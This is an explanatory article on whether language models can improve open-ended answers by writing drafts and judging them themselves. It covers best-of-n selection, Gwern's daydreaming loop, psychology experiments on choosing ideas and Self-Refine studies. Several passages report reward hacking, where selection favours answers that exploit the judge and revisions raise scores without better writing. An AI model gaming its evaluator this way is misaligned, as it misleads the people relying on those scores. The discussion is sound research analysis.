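# Can a language model improve its open-ended reasoning by generating ideas and judging them itself?

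## How a model generates ideas and judges them itself

In a self-judging loop, a language model acts as generator by writing several candidate answers to a task, then as judge by scoring them. It uses its scores to pick an answer, rewrite one, or change the model through further training. Developers build these loops because expert human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. A model may also learn little from these ratings once it performs as well as the people rating it, as *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) points out.

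For a sum or a computer program, someone can check whether the winning answer is right. Writing an essay or proposing a research idea is an open-ended task, meaning that it has many acceptable answers and no automatic test of which is best. Such tasks make up much of what people ask of chatbots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted about 35,000 short English queries from real users and classed three quarters of them as open-ended.

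On tasks like these, the model's own judgment may be the only one available. If that judgment carries information about quality that the first draft did not use, the loop improves the ideas. If it tracks only plausibility, meaning how likely or fitting the model rates an answer, the loop makes the model more confident in what it would have written anyway. An external signal is any information about quality from outside the model, such as the result of an experiment, a proof checker's output or a human rating. It removes some of the doubt about whether the ideas are improving. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) draws the same distinction between extrinsic feedback and intrinsic feedback, which relies only on the model's current knowledge.

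### Writing many answers and scoring them

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

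Two settings control how much the drafts differ. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. A top-p setting of 0.9 limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so every draft is the same and a judge has nothing to choose between.

Even with settings that encourage variety, a model's drafts are often very similar. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to one query exceeded 0.8, while answers paired at random across queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models gave 1,250 answers that formed two visible clusters, a large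 one around time as a river and a small one around time as a weaver. A model that writes sixteen drafts may therefore produce only one or two distinct ideas.

To score a draft, the program pastes it into a fresh prompt, asks the same model for a verdict, and reads the verdict from its reply. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried several forms of this request in *Mind the Gap*. In one, the model labels an answer correct or incorrect, and the score is the probability it gives the word "Correct". In another, it writes out its reasons and then gives a mark from 1 to 10. In a third, it compares drafts in pairs in a knockout tournament until one is left.

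Scores out of 10 are an imprecise way for a model to judge answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and their responses, with ten ratings of each response. Even the best judges departed from their own most common rating for a response about a quarter of the time. The judges also scored generously, since most answers look strong when there are no others to compare them with, and they often gave different responses the same score. Averaging several runs would reduce the random variation, but it wouldn't correct a preference that the model has in every run.

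### Three uses of a verdict

In the simplest use of the judge, the model writes n drafts, the judge scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Engineers call this best-of-n. It doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, and its result can't be better than the best of the n drafts.

Revision can produce answers that were not in the first batch. The judge criticizes a draft, and the model uses the criticism to write a new version. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, repeats this over several passes with one model in both roles. The new version may be better than anything in the first batch, but it may also be worse, and without an external signal the only check is another judgment by the same model.

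The program can also use the judge's verdicts to train the model, by collecting the drafts that the judge rated highly and training the model to write more like them. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this pattern generate-then-filter and shows how much the results depend on the filter. A method called STaR keeps a chain of reasoning if its final answer is correct, so someone must already know the answer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI filters drafts by how well they follow written safety principles. Other methods filter by the model's own judgement over many rounds. The survey warns that biases may then grow, because the same model both writes and judges the drafts.

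In Song and colleagues' formula, a model trained on the answers its judge selects improves by at least the gain in average quality from selection, minus the error training makes in copying those answers. If the judge's selections lower average quality, training on them can therefore make the model worse. A bad choice among drafts spoils only one answer, but a bad verdict used in training also affects later answers.

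### The daydreaming loop

*LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay by Gwern, addresses a puzzle raised by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Language models hold more knowledge than any person, and tens of millions of people had used them seriously, yet no model seemed to have produced a major unexpected insight. Gwern suspected that the models lacked something like the human habit of idle thought, in which people occasionally notice a connection between two seemingly unrelated memories, and he sketched a program that would add it.

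The program picks two concepts at random from a database. Prompted to act as a "creative synthesizer", the model looks for a deep, non-obvious connection between them, such as a hypothesis, an analogy or a research question. The prompt includes possible approaches, such as considering whether the two concepts represent a similar problem in different fields. Prompted to act as a critic, the model then scores the result from 1 to 10 on novelty (is the idea surprising?), coherence (does the reasoning hold?) and usefulness (could it lead to a testable hypothesis or a product?). Ideas that score well go back into the database, where later rounds can combine them with other material. Gwern also left open the option of training the model on these ideas.

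The storage step is meant to keep the search supplied with new pairs, since each new entry can be paired with all the old ones. Nearly all pairs produce nothing useful, so most of the work is wasted. Gwern guessed, by analogy with humans, that the loop could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, and he doubted that many users would pay that much for an occasional insight. He expected AI companies to run the loop instead, to produce training data that competitors could not copy.

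The premise is now out of date. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks of the 17-million-line formal proof found no errors. So models can contribute to breakthroughs, but computers can't check whether a new analogy is good the way they can check a proof, so this result doesn't show whether Gwern's critic prompt works.

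The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, describes an attempt to build the loop. In the first step, requests for "a concrete fact" kept returning the same few facts, so Goedecke asked a model for twenty facts per discipline and combined the lists by hand. The connections the model made between facts were vague. Given fungal networks and touch screens, for example, it might propose touch screens that exploit the networked nature of fungi, without explaining what that would mean. Results improved when Goedecke restricted the material to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem.

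Goedecke chose a problem he knew well, because in unfamiliar fields he often could not tell a good idea from a bad one. He concluded "It kind of works!", based on a few ideas that were new to him and seemed promising. This is one person's impression, without a count of hits and misses. The loop also included an external signal, Goedecke himself.

### Is judging easier than generating?

Gwern's reason for expecting the loop to work was that people find it easier to recognise a good thing than to make one. Laughing at a pun takes less than inventing it. The technical name for the advantage is the generation-verification gap: how much better outputs become when the model selects among them by its own verdicts. Song and colleagues define it as a difference between two averages,

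gap = (average quality after the judge's selection) − (average quality before it).

Defined this way, the gap can be zero or negative. Song and colleagues measured it on two sets of mathematics problems with known answers, sampling 128 answers per problem. The smallest models solved a fair share of the problems but had no positive gap with nearly any method of asking them to judge their answers. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring.

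A model may be better at judging answers than at writing them, because a verdict usually comes down to one choice among a few tokens, such as true or false, while writing an answer means sampling a long series of tokens, any of which can go wrong (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026, *The Future of Facts*). The researchers trained eight open models on 150 invented facts and tracked both skills. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and when training moved on to other things, they kept the ability to confirm it for longer. However, when the researchers changed a fact, the models produced the new answer and also kept confirming the old one.

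Facts are the easy case. Davidson and colleagues distinguish them from computational problems and aesthetic judgement. Checking the solution to a computational problem can take far less work than finding it. In aesthetic judgement, a reader may see that a passage is brilliant without being able to write it or explain why. Ideas and essays fall mostly into this last category, where the researchers say outputs are hard to measure objectively. The gap between judging and generating that matters most for open-ended work is therefore also the hardest to demonstrate.

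The closest evidence on models judging their own ideas comes from hard mathematics and is mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own step-by-step solutions to open-ended frontier problems, and human annotators decided which steps were right. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. The result is real, but the bar is not high, because a judge that approved every step would match the solving rate, and one that rejected every step would exceed it when most steps are wrong.

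*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of judging. On two popular benchmarks, models were much better at picking the right answer from a list than at producing it. But when they had to decide whether a single answer was correct, without a reference answer, they did hardly better than when they had to solve the problem. The daydreaming critic faces the second kind of task, since it sees one hypothesis at a time. A tournament between drafts would at least let it compare them.

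Better models may not settle the question either. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that as generators grow stronger, judges catch a much smaller share of the wrong answers, because the remaining errors are harder to detect. In a self-judging loop, the generator and the judge improve together, so a stronger judge also faces subtler mistakes.

### The arithmetic of best-of-n

Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how useful a given judge is. Suppose a model writes n drafts for one prompt, and quality is measured in standard deviations of that model's drafts, so that an average draft sits at 0 and about one in six lies above 1. The judge's scores are scaled in the same way. The correlation between score and quality, r, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for scores that carry no information. If score and quality together follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a draft with score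 s has an expected quality of r × s.

The program keeps the draft with the highest score. The expected value of the highest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution depends only on n, so

expected gain in quality = r × (expected maximum of n draws).

The rule is much older than language models. *A new coefficient* (Brogden, 1949) recalls an earlier proof that the correlation directly measures how efficient a selection is, meaning the gain from selecting with an imperfect test divided by the gain from selecting on the quality it is meant to predict. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern) tabulates the expected maxima, which then only need to be multiplied by the correlation. The correlation of 0.3 below and the −0.2 in the last column are illustrations, but researchers have measured how real judges correlate with experts.

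| Drafts (n) | Gain, perfect judge | Gain, judge with r = 0.3 | Change in originality if scores correlate with it at −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | −0.47 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

With 16 drafts, a perfect judge raises the quality of the pick by 1.77 standard deviations, from the middle of the pool to about the 96th percentile. The judge with a correlation of 0.3 raises it by 0.53, to about the 70th percentile, which is slightly less than a perfect judge achieves with two drafts. Going from 16 to 64 drafts adds only 0.17 with the weaker judge. Raising that judge's correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 would add as much without any extra drafts.

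Such a judge seldom picks the best idea in the pool. In Gwern's simulations, a judge with a correlation of 0.25 picks the best of 16 drafts 13% of the time, compared with 6% for choosing at random. Picking the best draft half the time would require a correlation of about 0.83. Gwern adds that this is a harsh test, because a pick can be good without being the best.

The last column matters most for ideas. Quality has several parts, and a judge's scores can rise with one and fall with another. If original ideas tend to score slightly lower (a correlation of −0.2), choosing the top scorer of 16 lowers originality by 0.35 standard deviations, even though the same choice can raise overall quality by 0.53. Gwern's critic awards marks for novelty, but choosing by its total score raises originality only if that total correlates positively with actual originality.

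All of this assumes that the drafts are independent draws from one distribution, that scores and quality are normally distributed, and that the relation between them stays linear up to the highest scores. The correlation must also be measured among drafts by the same model for the same prompt. A judge that can easily distinguish a professional's essay from a child's may give scores that barely correlate with quality among sixteen competent drafts. Jiang and colleagues, who collected 25 human ratings per example, found that model judges agree less well with people when answers are of similar overall quality and tastes differ. The gain is also measured in standard deviations of quality within the pool, so if the drafts hardly differ in quality, a gain of half a standard deviation may be too small for any reader to notice.

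The bell curve has held up well in one recent test. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, used a large model's judgments as a stand-in for true quality, and trained smaller judges on up to 300,000 of its pairwise preferences. The gains followed the pattern expected when a noisy judge picks among independent normal draws, with a fit of 97% to 99%. Quality rose with selection pressure until that pressure reached the logarithm of the number of preferences the judge had learned from. For best-of-n, selection pressure grows roughly as the logarithm of n. Beyond the limit, further selection brought nothing or did harm. These judges were separate models trained on outside preferences, whereas a model that judges its own drafts gets no new preferences from doing so.

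Gwern had a related worry that the search is "dangerously self-adversarial", and asked whether ideas should go to outside "oracles" before being stored. Picking the idea with the highest score favors ideas that the judge has overrated. In the example with 16 drafts and a correlation of 0.3 between score and quality, the winner's score is 1.77 standard deviations above average but its quality is only 0.53 above, so 70% of its apparent lead is error. In this mild case, the pick is overrated but still better than average.

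Selecting for a higher score can even lower true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that if a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality should always rise with the score. In the paper's experiments, true quality rose at first and then fell. Either the noise was not normal or the selection had found answers that exploited the judge. The second is reward hacking, which means raising the score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. In the daydreaming loop, an idea that exploited the judge would enter the database with a top score, and later rounds would build on it.

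## How well people pick the best of their own ideas

Gwern assumed that people recognize a good idea more easily than they produce one. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to write down ideas and then choose the best. In several of these experiments, the ideas people chose were on average no better than ideas picked at random from what they had written.

### A theory of trial and selection

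In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thinking works by blind variation and selective retention. A person produces ideas without knowing which will succeed, tests them, and keeps the ones that pass. Dean Simonton, who has since done the most to develop the theory, traces the arguments about it in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022).

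Many of the arguments are about the word "blind". Critics objected that creative people use their expertise rather than trying things at random. Simonton replies that expertise often just rules out ideas already known to fail, as when a modern chemist never considers phlogiston. But he accepts part of the blame for the confusion, because for years he called the theory Darwinian and treated blind variations as random. Campbell had never said that they must be random and had not cited Darwin. He later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", but the new term never caught on.

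Simonton now defines the terms with three numbers between 0 and 1: p is how readily an idea comes to mind, u is how useful it proves, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. Then

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

An idea is more blind the closer v is to 0. When a mathematician has to solve a quadratic equation, the standard formula comes to mind at once (p = 1), it works (u = 1), and the mathematician knows that it works (v = 1), so its creativity is 0. An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that proves very useful (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) has a creativity of 0.41.

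By this definition, people cannot foresee the value of their most creative ideas. They have to find it out afterwards, by trying the idea in the world or checking it against what they know of the world. Thomas Edison had to test candidate lamp filaments, and one that met most of his requirements could still fail on durability. This unpredictability is partly built into the formula, because surprise (1 − v) is one of the factors in creativity, and Simonton grants that the theory can look like a tautology. But the theory does predict that if people work blind, their later ideas should not be reliably better than their earlier ones, and they should sometimes return to an idea they had put aside.

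Gabora (2013) objects to the theory's account of selection. When a painter makes a series of sketches, as Picasso did for *Guernica*, each sketch changes the criteria for judging the next, so the painter isn't selecting from a single generation of competing sketches. This is a good reason to doubt that the theory describes how a painting develops. The objection is weaker when someone writes a list of ideas and then picks from it, as people did in the experiments below.

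Simonton also derived an "equal-odds rule", under which the share of successes among a person's attempts does not depend on how many attempts they make. Several researchers have challenged it. In his dissertation, *From Quantity to Quality* (2005), the psychologist Eric Rietzschel reports a small-scale exception. When asked how to improve health, students who had first answered questions about nutrition gave a larger share of ideas about nutrition, and those ideas were more original. The total number of ideas and their overall originality stayed the same. Exploring one part of a problem in depth seems to lead people past the obvious answers, although in these experiments the more original ideas were usually less feasible.

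### Does quantity breed quality?

In 1953, the advertising executive Alex Osborn based an office technique, brainstorming, on the premise that a longer list of ideas is more likely to contain an excellent one. Participants produce as many ideas as they can, withhold all criticism, welcome strange suggestions, and combine or improve what others have offered.

Suppose one idea in fifty is excellent. A person who writes 20 ideas then has a 33% chance of producing at least one excellent idea, and a person who writes 100 has an 87% chance. But if each picks one of their ideas at random, the chance that it is excellent is 2% in both cases. The extra 80 ideas help only a person who can tell which ones are good.

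The part of Osborn's claim about generating ideas has held up. Rietzschel reports that earlier studies found correlations of 0.69 and 0.82 between the number of ideas people produce and the number of good ones, while average quality hardly changes with quantity. But Osborn was wrong to predict that people would produce twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) describes a 1958 experiment in which people worked for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. When the researchers combined the lists of four people who had worked alone and removed the duplicates, the combined lists had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups produced. Later work found that groups produced fewer ideas mostly because their members had to take turns. People forget their ideas while waiting to speak and cannot think of new ones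 while listening.

Researchers concluded that people should brainstorm alone. They had counted the ideas and sometimes rated them, but had rarely asked anyone to choose.

### Choosing after a brainstorm

Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *Productivity is not enough*, asked 138 psychology students in Amsterdam for ways to improve teaching in their department. Some worked in groups of three, and others worked alone, with the lists of three people pooled for comparison. Each group then chose its four best ideas, and each person working alone chose the four best from their own list. A trained rater who did not know which ideas came from groups scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry it out.

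Three people working alone produced 57 ideas on average, while a real group produced 27. Of these, 13 of the lone workers' ideas and 4 of the groups' were above average on both scales. Yet the ideas the lone workers picked as their favorites were no better than the groups' picks. Neither set of favorites differed significantly from the average of all the ideas the same people had written. The number of good ideas on a list was unrelated to the originality of the ideas chosen from it (a correlation of 0.02).

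The students were satisfied with the ideas they chose. On a scale from 1 to 9, those in groups rated their satisfaction at 7.4 and those working alone rated theirs at 6.6. The difference was statistically significant, although the groups had not chosen better ideas.

Caution is warranted because people working alone never saw the pooled list, so each had only about a third of the good ideas to choose from. Originality was also low throughout, with averages around 1.5 out of 5, so even a skilled judge would have found few highly original ideas.

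Other experiments have had mixed results on whether longer lists lead to better choices. In a 2003 study by Putman and Paulus, which Rietzschel reviews, people generated ideas alone or together, then all chose among them in groups. Those who had generated alone chose more original ideas. Their five picks were 60% to 70% as original as the five most original ideas they could have picked, about the same as for the other groups. It is hard to tell whether that is good, because the study gives no figure for a random choice. Faure ran a similar experiment in 2004 and found no difference in the quality of the chosen ideas.

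### The preference for feasible ideas

Rietzschel tested whether people choose better ideas when told what counts as a good one. The experiment gave 30 new participants lists from the 2006 experiment and told half of them to look for originality and feasibility. These participants said they had used the criteria, but their choices were no better than those of people told to pick "the best".

He then tried to make people consider their ideas more carefully, in the first of two experiments that the three researchers published in 2010. Fifty-five students generated ideas for 15 minutes and chose one. One group first marked the ideas worth keeping, another first crossed out those that weren't, and a third chose directly. Crossing out left an average of 10 candidates, compared with 6 for marking, but didn't lead to better final choices. Telling some students to use originality and feasibility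 as criteria had no significant effect either. But with only about nine people in each of six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Among those told the criteria, the chosen ideas were somewhat more original than the average idea under all three selection methods.

In the second 2010 experiment, 85 students read the same 50 ideas and chose four. Half had to choose "the best" and half "the most creative". Each student also rated every idea, either before or after choosing. As a group, the students could tell which ideas were original. Their average ratings agreed closely with those of trained raters, with coefficients of 0.87 for originality and 0.82 for feasibility.

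The students did not choose the more original ideas unless they were asked for creative ones. The 50 ideas had an average originality of 2.18. Students asked to choose the best ideas picked ones averaging 1.96, significantly lower than a random draw would have given, while those asked to choose the most creative picked ones averaging 2.78. The students took "best" to mean practical and desirable. In a questionnaire, the harder they said they had tried to select the best ideas, the more they reported selecting for feasibility (a correlation of 0.64) and for what they would like to see happen (0.70), and the less they reported selecting for originality (−0.40).

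Students did not choose better ideas when they rated all 50 first. Rating may even have strengthened their belief that originality and feasibility conflict. Students who looked for creative ideas chose ones that were less feasible than average if they had rated the ideas first, but not if they hadn't.

The researchers returned to people's own ideas in an experiment published in 2014. They had 102 students generate ideas for 20 minutes and then choose one. Half were told to be as original as possible in both steps, and half were told to draw on their experience as students. The researchers also varied the topic, which was either teaching in general or only lectures. The narrower topic led students to produce more original ideas, but not to choose more original ones. The instruction to be original did lead them to choose more original ideas, and those ideas were no less feasible.

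The table compares the originality of the chosen ideas with that of all the available ideas, on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Instruction | Average of available ideas | Average of chosen ideas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, working alone | Choose the best | 1.56 | 1.50 | Not significant |
| 2006, in groups | Choose the best | 1.40 | 1.55 | Not significant |
| 2010, supplied list | Choose the best | 2.18 | 1.96 | Lower |
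| 2010, supplied list | Choose the most creative | 2.18 | 2.78 | Higher |
| 2014, own ideas | Use your experience | 2.19 | 2.12 | Not significant |
| 2014, own ideas | Be original | 2.31 | 2.64 | Higher |

In the 2010 experiment, telling people to select for originality changed which ideas they chose but not their preferences. They rated their satisfaction with their choices at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for those who picked the best.

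Whether the usual preference is a mistake depends on what the ideas are for. A department that wants to improve its lectures next term may do well to pick something practical, and students may know better than a rater which problems need solving. Nobody carried out the chosen ideas, so we can't know from the experiments which would have worked. Rietzschel argues for originality on the grounds that it is easier to make an unusual idea practical than to make a conventional idea original, which is plausible but which he offers as speculation. The case for calling the preference a mistake is strongest when the goal is to find something new, as in brainstorming.

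### What a biased choice does to a longer list

These results apply to any process that generates candidates and then selects among them. If the selection is no better than chance, only the average quality of the list matters. In the 2006 experiment, the average originality of a list correlated weakly (0.32) with the originality of the idea chosen from it.

A consistent preference for safe ideas is worse than random error, because a longer list usually contains more safe ideas to choose from. In the 2014 experiment, people who wrote more ideas chose slightly more feasible ones (a correlation of 0.22) but not more original ones, which hints at this effect. The earlier experiments show no such link, so the evidence is thin.

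Asking several people to vote would not remove a bias that they all share. Changing what people were asked to look for worked better. The 2010 students already had the information they needed to find original ideas, and they used it when told to. However, the successful instructions were to look for originality, which is also what the raters scored. The experiments therefore show that people can aim at a named quality, but not that they can find the idea that will turn out best overall.

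### Whether someone else should choose

If people favor their own ideas for personal reasons, an outsider might choose better. Zhu, Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2020), in *Creativity*, tested this by having participants write six ideas for solving a societal problem. The person who wrote them and another person were each asked to pick the most creative of the six. Their choices were equally creative, but no more creative than the average idea in the set. This conflicts with the gains from creativity instructions in the 2010 and 2014 studies, though there may have been less to gain with only six ideas to choose from.

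A break before choosing may help people pick their best idea. Ritter, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis (2012), in *Creativity*, compared people who wrote down ideas at once, after deliberate thought, or after distraction. The distracted participants generated ideas about as well as those who had thought deliberately, but were better at selecting their most creative one. The researchers attribute this to unconscious thought.

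Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, compared groups that worked together throughout with groups whose members worked alone before meeting. They judged each group by the best ideas it identified, since an organization usually develops only a few. The groups whose members first worked alone produced more ideas, and better ones on average. Their evaluations agreed only very weakly with independent ratings, and those of the groups that worked together throughout did not agree at all.

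Accounts of the study differ on which arrangement produced the best idea. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Group Dynamics May Be Killing Innovation* credits the mixed groups. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, Girotra recommends a pure brainstorming group for finding the best idea, because the quality of such groups' ideas varied more. But the same article adds that these groups are bad at recognizing their best ideas, partly because members tend to agree with the boss.

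Justin Berg, a professor at Stanford's business school, compared circus professionals' forecasts with the reactions of a real audience. According to Lee (2016), Berg's team collected more than 150 videos of circus acts and showed ten to each of 339 professionals. Some created acts, and others were managers who chose acts for shows. They predicted how much audiences would like, share and financially support each act, and more than 13,000 audience members then gave their reactions.

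Creators overestimated the success of their own acts, but they predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers did. Their advantage came from novel acts, which managers tended to undervalue. Some novel acts flopped, but others were among the most successful in the study. Most of the managers had once been creators, so experience of creating did not stop them from undervaluing novel acts. Creators lost some of their advantage if their own weak ideas had succeeded with audiences.

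Berg's result is compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues. People who overrate all their own ideas by the same amount will misjudge how well each will do but still rank them correctly. The overrating matters when they compare their ideas with other people's, or decide whether any of their own is good enough to pursue.

To find out why creators judged better, Berg randomly assigned participants either to invent new products or to write criteria for evaluating them. All of them then ranked four product ideas that Berg had already tested on consumers. Those who had invented products were more likely to rank the winning product first. Berg concludes that generating ideas opens people to new ways an idea might succeed, while evaluation alone makes them rely on what worked before. But the winning product was also highly novel, so a greater taste for novelty could have produced the same result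 without better judgment. Repeating the experiment with a set in which the best product was conventional would separate the two explanations.

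## Asking a model to check and revise its own answers

The people in those experiments mostly chose from finished lists, but a language model can also revise a draft in response to its own criticism. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues claimed in *Self-Refine* (2023) that this improves answers on many kinds of task without any training or outside feedback. Later that year, other researchers tested the claim on reasoning problems and found that revision usually made the answers worse.

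### The Self-Refine results

Self-Refine prompts a single model three times, first to write a draft, then to give feedback on it, and then to write a new version that follows the feedback. The program repeats the last two steps up to four times and returns the last version. It keeps the earlier drafts and feedback in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

The prompts contain worked examples, which show the model how to name a specific fault and propose a fix. If a program adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, useful feedback would be that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n + 1)/2. The worked examples give the model a little outside information about what the researchers count as an improvement.

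The researchers tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table gives the results for GPT-4, in percent.

| Task | Measure | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Judgments of readability | 27.4 | 56.2 |
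| Writing with 20 to 30 required concepts | Share of concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Share of programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving mathematics problems | Share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The large gains came on open-ended tasks, most of them scored by preference. People compared some of the outputs without knowing which was which, and GPT-4 also judged outputs in place of people. In dialogue, the scores for the original and revised replies add up to 100, so they are the percentages of comparisons each one won. The revised reply won about three times in four, but the 49-point lead doesn't measure how much better the winning replies were.

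Math scores barely improved because the model rarely detected its own errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

On some tasks, the feedback mattered. ChatGPT scored 43 on reversing sentiment with specific feedback, 31 with generic feedback and 0 with none. People also preferred the revised outputs to each of four unrevised drafts, so Self-Refine did more than give the model extra attempts. The researchers read 35 cases in which revision had failed and blamed the feedback in nearly all of them. It put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model carried it out badly.

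### The test without an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined how earlier methods had succeeded on reasoning problems. Some had used oracle labels, meaning that the program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising once the answer was right, so revision could never spoil a correct answer. On a multiple-choice question, a request to revise again also signaled to the model that its last choice was wrong, which left fewer options.

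The researchers repeated the procedure with and without the answer key. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 scored 76% with its first answers and 90% after revising with the key. Without the key, it fell to 38% after one round. On school mathematics, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key but fell to 89% after two rounds without it. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62% to 36.5% on the same kind of problem. GPT-4 Turbo lost only a point or two over two rounds, and none of the three feedback prompts the researchers tried improved on its first answers.

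On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. Asking the model to find faults in its answer also pushes it towards reporting some, whether or not they exist.

Huang and colleagues had two further objections to earlier studies. One was that revising takes several calls to the model, which could instead produce several independent answers, from which a program takes the most common. This majority vote, which some developers also use as a training reward, needs no judge. The researchers compared it with a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticized each other's solutions. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on school mathematics and the vote scored 88.2%, while a single answer scored 76.7%.

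That experiment tested debate rather than Self-Refine. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) later compared Self-Refine with voting, using four model calls for each. On the same mathematics problems, Self-Refine raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 82.5% to 83.0%, while voting raised it to 86.4%. With GPT-4o mini, Self-Refine scored a point lower than a single answer, and voting scored a point higher.

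The other objection concerned the first prompt. In Self-Refine's task with required concepts, this prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of them, and the requirement became clear only in the feedback. Revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, a later version of the same model scored 82% on its first attempt, and revision then lowered the score to 75%. At least one of the large gains on open-ended tasks therefore came mostly from feedback that clarified the task. The dialogue feedback, which graded replies on qualities such as engagement, may have helped in the same way, but nobody tested this.

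Huang and colleagues limited their conclusion to reasoning. They accepted that a model can often tell whether a reply is inappropriate or in the wrong style, and that revision can improve such replies.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Revising an answer takes two skills, finding errors and correcting them. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and recorded the first wrong step, if any, in each. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly about where it was. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, for 53% of the solutions. PaLM 2 did so for at most 25%.

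The researchers then told PaLM 2 which step was wrong and had it rewrite the solution from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and made at most 11% of the right ones wrong. Rewriting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%, so roughly half of the corrections came from trying again and the rest from knowing which step was wrong. The researchers estimated that a judge would have to locate errors correctly about 60% to 70% of the time for the rewriting to do more good than harm on most of the puzzles.

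A model that can't locate an error might still recognize the better of two answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this with 14 models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then chose the best. The questions covered mathematics, trivia, common misconceptions and open-ended instructions. In 54 of 56 tests, the chosen answers were not significantly better than answers picked at random. The two exceptions were both in trivia, where the scores rose by 2 and 3 points. The strongest models usually did slightly better than chance, but GPT-4 Turbo never gained as much as 2 points.

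When the researchers replaced the wrong answers with obviously wrong ones, such as a number 100 times too large, the models chose correctly more often. So the models could tell good answers from bad ones when the bad ones looked implausible. But a model usually makes a mistake because the wrong answer is plausible to it.

The same team re-ran five of Self-Refine's tasks and had each model compare its later versions with its earlier ones. The models chose the later version between 47% and 59% of the time, depending on the task. Some revisions ignored the feedback. In the task that required the text to include certain concepts, the model kept making its text longer, and in the readability task it made variable names longer. Because the models were the judges here, these results don't refute the human preferences in the original study. They do show how a score can rise without the writing getting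 better. In later experiments, too, the score rose but human ratings did not rise with it.

### What newer models can do

All these models are now several generations old. Researchers have since trained models to correct themselves, either on examples of good corrections or by rewarding successful ones. Li and colleagues point out that such training takes a lot of human-annotated data. A model trained this way may revise its answers without help, but it has already received an external signal during training.

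Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often appear to check their work. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes writes "Wait" and then tries a new approach. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in these models' chains of thought with the final one. Most later checks confirmed the first answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

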